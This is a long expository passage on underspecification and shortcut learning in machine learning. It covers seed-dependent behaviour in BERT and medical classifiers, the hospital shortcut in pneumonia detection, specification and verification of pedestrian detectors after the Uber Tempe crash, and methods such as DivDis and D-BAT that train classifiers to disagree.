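In medicine, the team tested a pipeline that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. Two classifiers that differed only in their seed were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. In a pipeline for recognising skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy on particular skin types varied. The team found a similar problem in predicting kidney injury, where the seed affected how far a model relied on signs of hospital routine instead of the patient's physiology. Both imaging pipelines were research versions validated only on randomly held-out data. D'Amour and Heller (2021) point out in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that reporting guidelines for medical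 studies already include tests on outside data. The results therefore support requiring such tests, but they don't show that approved devices fail in this way.

### A hundred retrainings of one language classifier

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Engineers pretrain it on a large body of text and then fine-tune it for a task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times for each task, giving a hundred classifiers per task. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. For the stress test, they compared a sentence about a person in some occupation with one about a man and one about a woman. They then measured how closely the difference between the two scores followed the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the hundred classifiers. In a second task, which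 was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy on the ordinary test was only weakly related to these correlations, so a classifier could do the task well without relying heavily on gender.

An earlier experiment found a much wider spread. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93 per cent of examples on average.

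The stress test used sentence pairs that share words but differ in structure. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a classifier that only checks for shared words would get this wrong. Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Results were fairly consistent in five of the test's six main categories, though, so the seed mainly affected one particular behaviour.

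McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that the copies that generalised and those that matched words lie in separate basins, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

Some differences between seeds are only noise from a small test set, but such noise cannot account for a range of 66 points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT a thousand times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The estimated deviation on unlimited data from the same source was only 0.21, so choosing the run with the best score would have gained very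 little. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real.

### When the shortcut raises the held-out score

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. In an underspecified pipeline, some of the classifiers that pass the ordinary test also behave as intended, and choosing one of them does not reduce held-out accuracy. In a structural conflict, using a shortcut improves held-out accuracy, so selecting classifiers by the ordinary test favours those that use it.

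Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented such a conflict using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2 per cent of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Knowing which hospital an image came from therefore helped greatly in predicting its label, and a network trained to identify the source was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from each.

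The researchers trained a pneumonia classifier on images from both hospitals. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. The results were as follows:

| Method and test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained classifier, new images from both hospitals | 0.931 |
| Trained classifier, Mount Sinai images only | 0.805 |
| Trained classifier, NIH images only | 0.733 |
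| Trained classifier, images from Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking by hospital alone, images from both hospitals | 0.861 |

The classifier scored much lower within either hospital than on the two together, which suggests that much of the pooled score came from distinguishing the hospitals. The estimate for Indiana is imprecise because the images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but its entire 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.745 to 0.885, is well below 0.931.

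To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out data. When the rates differed about tenfold, performance on held-out data improved, but performance in Indiana did not. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the researchers changed how useful the shortcut was while keeping the number of patients from each hospital fixed. They acknowledge that other differences between the hospitals may have contributed to the original result.

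Retraining with new seeds and keeping the copy with the best held-out score would make this problem worse. Designers have to accept a lower score on the pooled data, or change the data so that the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis.

### Accuracy that rises in step

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence against a pessimistic reading. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on data from a different source. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line once the researchers rescaled the axes to spread out accuracies near 0 and 100 per cent. The fit explained 99.6 per cent of the variance for a newly collected ImageNet test set and 98.4 per cent for satellite images from later years.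 Longer training, more data and different settings moved models along the line.

On these shifts, held-out accuracy predicts very well which model will do better on the shifted data. The better model may still not be good enough, because accuracy under shift was often much lower than held-out accuracy.

The pattern also has exceptions. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on held-out microscope images of tissue scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on images from a hospital absent from training. Averaging over ten runs of each model did not remove the variation. In photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on other images followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but in satellite images both kinds followed the same line.

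*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the trend can reverse when the training data contains both a spurious cue and enough wrong labels. In its experiments with coloured digits and satellite images, models with higher held-out accuracy then did worse under shift. For the satellite images, the usual trend returned when training stopped before the network had fitted all the wrong labels.

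Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many popular benchmarks change the style or source of the images but leave the harmful shortcuts intact. A classifier that recognises cows by grass will look robust if the new cows also stand on grass. They derive conditions under which a benchmark tests reliance on shortcuts, and show that such a benchmark should not have a strong positive trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, though most of the leading benchmarks have one.

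A second team, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), searched the shifted test sets of common benchmarks in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which higher held-out accuracy predicted lower accuracy under shift. Any such search will find some reversals by chance, so the argument depends on the subsets being large and having a recognisable theme, and the team reports that they meet both conditions. If so, the straight-line relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift holds on average but is a poor guide to particular groups of inputs.

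Very large training sets make the evidence harder to interpret. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that collections gathered from the web may already include the image styles that are supposed to be new in a test. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) similarly finds that standard benchmarks are too easy for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, possibly because of such overlap. The high scores still matter to users, because training on more kinds of image helps avoid distribution shift, but they do not show how the model would handle kinds of image missing from its training set.

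### Training across environments and groups

Several training methods are meant to remove shortcuts by using information about where each example came from. One of them, invariant risk minimisation, requires data from several environments, such as different farms. Suppose shape predicts the animal in 85 per cent of photographs at each of two farms, while background predicts it in 90 per cent at one farm and 60 per cent at the other. With both cues recorded as ±1, the best weight on shape alone is $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$ at both farms. The best weight on background alone is 2.20 at the first farm and 0.41 at the second. The method penalises features whose best weights differ between environments, so it should favour shape here. If background predicted equally well at both farms, its best weight would be the same at both and the method would not penalise it.

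Group-robust training requires a group label for each photograph, such as "cow on sand", and reduces the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. A simpler version gives the groups equal total weight. In the cow example where 1 per cent of photographs conflict, equal weighting changes the direction of the first training step from $(1, 2.94)$ to $(1, 0)$, which ignores the background. Large networks can lose much of the benefit, because a network that fits every training photograph has almost no loss in any group.

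These methods have often failed to beat ordinary training. DomainBed, a shared testing framework, compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

Recent results still show little advantage for invariant risk minimisation. One standard task is to train on three of the four styles in a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and test on the fourth. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training averages 83.8 per cent accuracy on this task and invariant risk minimisation 81.1. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which keeps most of the network frozen,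 both average 62.2 per cent. Newer methods do better in both papers. The best in the first reaches 87.3 per cent, but it changes the network's architecture as well as its training. The second reports gains of roughly two to four points for its own method on three datasets.

Salaudeen and Chiou's team argues that the benchmarks leave shortcuts intact. If so, a tie on them is weak evidence that the methods fail at their real purpose, though it does undermine earlier claims of success on the same benchmarks.

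Choosing among corrected models is also difficult. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a medical image dataset on which models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test set, even when the researchers knew which images contained the shortcut. Some did worse than the uncorrected model. Choosing the model with the highest validation score still worked on average, but it was about as good as choosing at random when an automatic method supplied the group labels.

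Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looked for a way to predict when a network would begin to fail without a shortcut, using no examples that lacked the shortcut. Small networks learned to tell low digits from high ones in images where a coloured pixel indicated the answer. Depending on the seed, some soon began to fail on images without the pixel, some failed much later, and some did not fail during the experiment. A simple predictor used only measurements from training, such as the loss and the network's confidence, to predict whether a network would fail within 200 steps. It was correct in 74 per cent of a balanced set of cases, but only 58 per cent when applied to a different architecture. Building the predictor still required images without the pixel, to establish when each network had failed.

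### The smallest edit that separates two rules

A stress test is most useful when the candidate classifiers disagree on it. Among the email rules that fit the same five labels, "has a link" and "has a link and comes from a stranger" both classify a stranger's message with a link as spam. If a tester changes the sender to a known one, only the first rule still classifies the message as spam. If the original message is in lower case, the tester has to both remove the link and add capitals to separate the second rule from "comes from a stranger and has a link or capitals".

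*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm that works like active learning, except that the answers come from the system under test. At each step, the algorithm makes the lowest-cost permitted edit on which two candidate descriptions of the system disagree, then discards any candidate that predicted the response wrongly. If the initial set included a correct description, then once no permitted edit within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates, they all agree with the system on every such edit.

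The experiments used images of three handwritten digits in which each digit's colour depended on its numerical value. The label depended on the numbers, but colour predicted it just as well. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images, but misclassified 26 per cent of images in which the researchers had edited one digit. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, the error on edited images fell to 3 per cent with enough data.

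The algorithm then audited 18 networks, built so that each digit's contribution passed through a single known unit. It used an average of 13.6 edits per image and took about an eighth of the total effort of choosing edits at random. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the candidates included a correct description.

The condition about the candidates is a serious limitation. Some of the networks bypassed a unit that every candidate description relied on. When the audit included interventions on that unit, up to 97 per cent of the resulting guarantees were false, and the algorithm did not flag them because all the candidates contained the same error. Twenty additional random tests exposed 69 per cent of the false guarantees, so Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend some random testing alongside targeted testing. Finding the least demanding edit that separates the candidates can also take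 impractically long in large systems, and ordinary networks do not have a single unit for each digit.

### Asking clinicians what the data leave open

Such an audit can reveal which rule a classifier follows, but someone still has to decide which rule it should follow. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) put that question to doctors. They used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would survive for ten years. An ordinary model made of many small decision trees sometimes predicted higher average survival as the cancer stage or another sign of severity got worse. Five clinicians answered a survey about how each feature should affect survival if the others stayed the same. The team settled on nine features, including age and cancer stage, for which a higher value should never raise predicted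 survival, and built this requirement into training.

With 68,345 training patients, the models with and without the requirements both had an AUC of 0.77. The requirements did not measurably reduce performance on the held-out test, as one would expect if the pipeline was underspecified. The team also trained both kinds of model on smaller random samples, 300 of each size. With 100 or 200 patients, the requirements improved performance. With more patients, the two kinds performed equally well, but their predictions for individual patients still differed. This difference shrank as the samples grew and then levelled off, so more data of the same kind did not make the unconstrained model learn the clinicians' rule.

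Equal performance does not show that the clinicians were right, because the constraint would erase even a real rise in survival over part of a feature's range, and the AUC might hardly change. The patients in the study were also somewhat healthier than those in the original records, so a strange curve could reflect how the researchers selected patients as well as how the model learned. The constraint is therefore justified by medical knowledge from outside the dataset.

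Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from how it handled individual patients. Six clinicians each compared 36 pairs of charts showing which features had most influenced the two models' predictions. The clinicians preferred the constrained model more clearly when the charts differed more. This is encouraging for training on expert preferences, but the experiment was small and deliberately included many patients for whom the models disagreed strongly. A survey about general rules also covers cases that no clinician reviews, if the designers can name the features that the rules concern.

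## Writing requirements for a pedestrian detector

Clinicians can state a rule about cancer stage because the stage is a column in the patient's record. A camera image contains only pixels, so rules for a pedestrian detector are much harder to state. Engineers still need such rules because other software in a self-driving car relies on the detector's output to decide when to brake.

### The crash in Tempe, Arizona

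On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman and what path it had predicted for her:

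| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
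| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman was walking across the road, but each time its classification of her changed, the software stopped using the evidence of her movement to predict her path.

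The correct label would have helped only if the software had kept it. The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict from their speed that they would cross, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block.

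The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. To reduce false alarms, Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second in such cases, so that the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. The car then sounded an alert and began to slow gently, but hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

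Within Uber's limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, the distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been just early enough.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. None of these changes depends on a better classifier. The NTSB attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects, so the crash is not evidence that the classifier had learned a shortcut. The path predictor relied on labels staying the same from one moment to the next, and the design did not account for labels that changed.

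### Why "pedestrian" has no complete definition

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) compares the requirement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" with "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". Engineers can state the obstacle requirement precisely and program it using radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They cannot do this for the pedestrian requirement, because nobody can list necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian.

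ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, assumes that engineers completely specify each component's safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the standard's recommended methods still work without a specification, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods still apply if people can understand how the component works. If there is a specification but nobody can understand the component, 97 per cent of the testing methods apply but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. A neural pedestrian detector usually lacks a complete specification and is also too hard for people to understand.

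They recommend using machine learning only where ordinary programming cannot do the job. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, so it may not need to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles. They acknowledge that this fails when a collision is unavoidable and the car must choose what to hit. It was also difficult to apply in the Tempe crash. The sensors detected an object more than five seconds before impact, but avoiding it required predicting its movement, and Uber's software based those predictions partly on the object's class.

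### Partial specifications

A partial specification restricts the classifier's answers without fully determining them, and leaves the rest to the examples. For a classifier $F$ and an image $x$, Salay and Czarnecki define sufficient and necessary conditions as follows:

$$C_{\text{suf}}(x) \Rightarrow F(x) = \text{yes}, \qquad F(x) = \text{yes} \Rightarrow C_{\text{nec}}(x)$$

Their example of a sufficient condition is a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected. A person in a wheelchair does not meet it but is still a pedestrian. Their example of a necessary condition is being less than 8 feet tall. A mannequin in a shop window meets both conditions, so they also suggest rules about context, for example, that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window.

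One such requirement can replace many labels. Eight rules for the email filter fitted all five labels, but only two of them also meet the requirement that mail from known senders is never spam. In a filter with a thousand features, the same requirement would determine the label of every message from a known sender.

Terms like "leg" and "torso" have no complete definition in pixels either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* calls this the grounding problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using other trained networks to stand in for such terms in a logical formula. A proof then shows that the classifier agrees with the stand-in. But the stand-in also learned from examples, so it may have learned the wrong concept too.

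Engineers can also use a partial specification to choose training data, add a penalty to the loss, or check outputs while the car is driving. For instance, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) identified attributes commonly associated with the concept "pedestrian", such as a wheelchair, and used them to extend a set of training images. Some useful checks don't require a definition of a pedestrian. For example, the label of a single object should not change from vehicle to bicycle within two seconds. In Tempe, a monitor for such changes would have shown that the labels were unreliable.

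An invariant is another kind of partial specification. It requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. For example, a detector that recognizes a pedestrian should still do so if everything in the picture moves one pixel to the right or if a little snow is added.

### What people can still recognise

An invariant for snow needs a limit, because enough snow hides anyone. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets such limits by measuring human performance. About 2,000 participants looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. The researchers degraded the photographs in eight ways, including blur, frost and noise, and measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1. They then found the level at which people's accuracy dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for frost and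 0.48 for random colour changes.

One of their requirements is that a classifier should be at least as accurate on photographs degraded up to this level as on the originals. Another is that degrading a photograph should not change the classifier's label more often than a barely visible change does. Engineers can check the second requirement without knowing the correct labels.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The test adds an allowance for sampling error, so a classifier could fail with only a small drop in accuracy. ResNet-50, for example, scored 99.5 per cent on clean photographs and 99.1 per cent on noisy ones. To pass, it would have needed to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy photographs than on the clean ones. Other failures reflected real losses of accuracy. One classifier fell from 99.4 per cent to 91.3 per cent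 when the researchers changed the contrast of low-resolution images.

The limits apply only to the task and type of image that people saw. The limit for frost was 0.61 with the low-resolution images. More importantly, these requirements compare a classifier's behaviour before and after a change, so a classifier that recognises cars by the road beneath them can pass if the road remains visible.

Railway engineers similarly have to decide when a driverless train is good enough. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses human benchmarks such as the distance at which drivers notice an obstacle and their reaction time.

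### Operating conditions and permitted error rates

Designers can also limit the conditions under which they promise that a system will work. Uber restricted testing in Tempe to speeds of up to 45 miles per hour, roads other than highways, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but allowed driving at night. The crash happened on a dry, lit city street at a permitted speed, so the car met all of these conditions. The conditions covered the road and the weather but not what pedestrians might do. A list like this can reduce distribution shift only in the respects its writers thought of.

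Engineers can set a maximum error rate within the stated conditions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives one for a component that detects airport signs while an aircraft taxis. The average probability of missing a sign must be below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 15,000 independent trials under the conditions of actual use, without a miss. Even then, the detector could miss every sign in some situation that arises once in 10,000 operations, because the requirement limits only the average.

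### Putting the cost of errors into the loss

Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for nothing. Engineers often express such a difference by giving one kind of error more weight in the loss function. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this on chest X-rays, weighting cases of pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other cases. They also trained classifiers with the ordinary loss and adjusted the predictions afterwards. With two classes, the adjustment changes a predicted probability $q$ to

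$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1 - q)}$$

The classifiers trained on the weighted loss did worse on that loss than those trained ordinarily and then adjusted, with an average over five runs of 0.805 compared with 0.749. Autor and colleagues argue that heavy weighting reduces the benefit of learning to distinguish cases. The formula turns a probability of 10 per cent into 92 per cent and one of 50 per cent into 99 per cent, so a classifier trained on the weighted loss gains little by telling such patients apart.

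The effect on final diagnoses was smaller, and there was no average improvement for two of the four conditions that the team studied separately. Weighted training also did better than ordinary training without any adjustment, so the relative harm of different errors has to be taken into account at some stage. The finding concerns how well the classifiers learned and is not evidence that they had a different target. For a pedestrian detector, it suggests training for accurate probabilities and letting the braking software account for the harm of each error. If failing to brake for a pedestrian is treated as 99 times as harmful as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian in its path exceeds 1 per cent.

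Weighting some errors more heavily than others also cannot determine which cue a classifier uses. In the cow-and-camel example, if cows had 99 times the weight, every training step would still point along $(1, 3)$, and the unit would still classify by background.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, surveys properties that engineers can state mathematically. Some compare the outputs for two inputs. Monotonicity, for example, might require that a higher income never hurts a loan application, and some fairness properties require similar outputs for similar people. Others restrict the outputs for a region of inputs, or concern the distribution of inputs, the coverage of tests, behaviour over time, the learning algorithm or the whole system.

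Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns local robustness. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, a classifier $f$ is locally robust up to a distance $\beta$ if

$$\forall \delta: \quad \lVert \delta \rVert < \beta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x + \delta) = y$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is its size. A proof covers infinitely many altered images, which testing cannot do, and rules out adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to cause an error) within distance $\beta$ of $x$. For a single weighted sum, the proof is one line, because a change smaller than $\beta$ alters the score by less than $\beta$ times the length of the weight vector. For a deep network, a verifier can calculate the range of possible values layer by layer. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so this method can fail to prove a property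 that holds.

The proof does not cover other images, and a robust classifier can still have learned the wrong concept. Suppose the cows in the earlier example are pedestrians and the grass is a crosswalk. In the training data, every pedestrian is on a crosswalk and no other object is. The unit from that example has weights of 0.5 for shape and 1.5 for the crosswalk. Its score for the training input $(1, 3)$ is 5. Its weight vector has length 1.58, so no change to the input smaller than $5/1.58 = 3.16$ can change its classification. A unit that uses only shape, with weights of 5 and 0, is robust only up to a distance of 1.

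The crosswalk unit is as robust on its training data as any weighted sum can be. Yet it gives a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, $(1, -3)$, a score of −4 and classifies the person as something else. Moving the input by less than 2.53 does not change this wrong answer. A verifier that checks only labelled images from the original source would miss this error.

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) points out that requiring the same robustness at every possible input makes no sense for a classifier. A series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road. If no tiny change could alter the label, both pictures would have the same label.

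Seshia and colleagues propose measuring similarity between scenes instead of pixels. Two scenes might show the same person and differ only in whether that person is standing on a crosswalk. Requiring the same answer for both would expose a detector that uses the crosswalk as a shortcut. But the designers would need a mathematical description of scenes and of how each one produces an image.

### What current standards ask for

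The Tempe car's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. Salay and Czarnecki described a draft of ISO 21448. Under that draft, engineers were to consider the limits of sensors and algorithms when analysing hazards, and to test whole vehicles for them, but there were no requirements for developing the software.

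ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It describes properties that manufacturers can use to argue that a learned component poses no unreasonable risk. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements from sources that include safety analyses, a definition of the input space and weaknesses discovered during operation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use it with the two older standards, and that they need to repeatedly revise the requirements for the AI component and the surrounding system in light of each other.

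*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds that neither older standard explicitly mentions deep networks. It considers ISO/PAS 8800, which recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing, the most comprehensive guidance, but concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the networks' limitations. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It says no one has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and rely on a human driver in others. By February 2026, ISO had marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

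### Guarantees and the model of the world

Some AI safety researchers want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe, an approach often called guaranteed safe AI. According to *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a typical proof of this kind needs a description of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification of correct behaviour.

The case for this approach is that a proof covers every situation the model allows, including ones that no tester would think of. Other people can check it without trusting the developer. The specification can also apply to the whole system, which avoids defining a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues give this example for automatic braking:

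$$G\,[\,\text{car moving} \Rightarrow \text{distance to any object} > \Delta\,]$$

$G$ means "at all times", and $\Delta$ is a minimum safe distance. They caution that such a formula does not provide a specification for the network inside the system, although it can help engineers decide where to look for failures.

Critics object that the hard part of proving a system safe is specifying how the world behaves. Suppose Uber had proved that its car would never hit an object that followed the path its software predicted. Even with a correct proof, the car would still have hit the woman, because she did not follow that path.

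A more cautious model could allow any person to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, which requires no prediction of anyone's goals. However, a car at 45 miles per hour takes about 3.6 seconds to stop within Uber's braking limits, and a person running at 3 metres per second covers almost 11 metres in that time. The car would therefore have to slow down whenever anyone stood within 11 metres of its path, which on a city street is most of the time. The proof would also have to assume that the sensors detect every person, and for a learned detector that assumption again rests on examples.

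## A face classifier whose training images fit two rules

Examples don't fully specify what a word like "pedestrian" means, but ordinary training returns a single classifier. Some researchers instead train several classifiers that fit the same examples, look for inputs on which they disagree, and ask a person about those inputs.

### Smiling faces that say "HAPPY"

In 2022 the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a set of images described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with a word written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and non-smiling faces always carry "SAD". A classifier can fit every label either by reading the word or by recognising the expression.

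An ordinary network may well classify the images by the word, because the word is more prominent than the expression. It would be a mistake to use the word if the designers wanted to detect emotions, or the expression if they wanted to extract text. The post calls either mistake "goal misgeneralisation", although the classifier only outputs a label.

The benchmark adds a set of unlabelled images that includes smiling faces with the word "SAD" and non-smiling faces with the word "HAPPY". The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images that conflict in this way. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, 100 of every 1,000 unlabelled images are conflicting, but they are not marked as conflicting. The algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression.

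The test images contain equal numbers of all four combinations. A pair of classifiers that gets the non-conflicting half right and guesses on the rest scores 75 per cent, so only scores above that show progress. The benchmark measures the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90 per cent accuracy, and average performance at mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. Aligned AI's methods, then unpublished, scored 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent and averaged 90.3 per cent over the range.

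One reader commented that the task resembles clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and match two of them to the labelled images. The other two groups can be assigned in four ways, so four rules based on these cues fit the labels: the word rule, the expression rule, answering "happy" only when both cues are happy, and answering "happy" whenever at least one is.

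Armstrong's name for the wider problem is concept extrapolation. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define it as reproducing the intended concept on a new source of data, using labelled examples from the old source and only unlabelled ones from the new. If several concepts agree perfectly on the old source, this is impossible without more information. They therefore set an intermediate goal of learning one classifier for each concept. (Armstrong discusses when extrapolation is possible, and whether there is only one right answer, in an interview by Filan (2022), in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.)

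### Training classifiers to disagree

Training several networks from different random weights is not enough, because simplicity bias can lead all of them to the same cue. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis that rewards differences directly. It trains one network with several "heads", which are separate output layers on top of shared lower layers. With two heads $f_1$ and $f_2$, training reduces

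$$L(f_1) + L(f_2) + \lambda_1 I(f_1, f_2) + \lambda_2\,[D(f_1) + D(f_2)]$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss on the labelled images. $I$ is the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. $D$ penalises a head whose share of "happy" answers on the unlabelled images differs from the share the designers expect. Without $D$, a head could make $I$ zero by giving every unlabelled image the same answer. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the two penalties.

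Suppose the mix rate is 50 per cent and all four combinations of word and expression are equally common. The word and the expression are then independent, so the outputs of a head that uses the word and a head that uses the expression have no mutual information. Each head also outputs "happy" for half the images. No other pair of the four rules that fit the labels has both properties. For example, the rule that requires both cues outputs "happy" for only a quarter of the images.

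Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because two heads could use the same feature and still disagree on every unlabelled image, if one reversed the other's answers.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do seek maximum disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains in the ordinary way. The second reduces its own loss on the labelled images plus a multiple of the following penalty for each unlabelled image:

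$$A = -\ln\,[\,p_1(1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)p_2\,]$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "happy". If the first network gives 0.99, the penalty is 3.92 when the second also gives 0.99, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 0.02 when it gives 0.01.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case, which the cows and camels can illustrate. Suppose the first network classifies by background, and the unlabelled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass. The second network has to match the labels for cows on grass and camels on sand. To disagree with the first network on the unlabelled photographs, it also has to classify a cow on sand as a cow and a camel on grass as a camel. Only classifying by animal meets both requirements.

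They also tested D-BAT on images with deliberate shortcuts and on more natural collections. The unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images, and the researchers reported the better of the two networks, chosen by its accuracy on validation data:

| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour predicts the label in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Clothing, with a digit that predicts the label | 52.9% | 94.8% |
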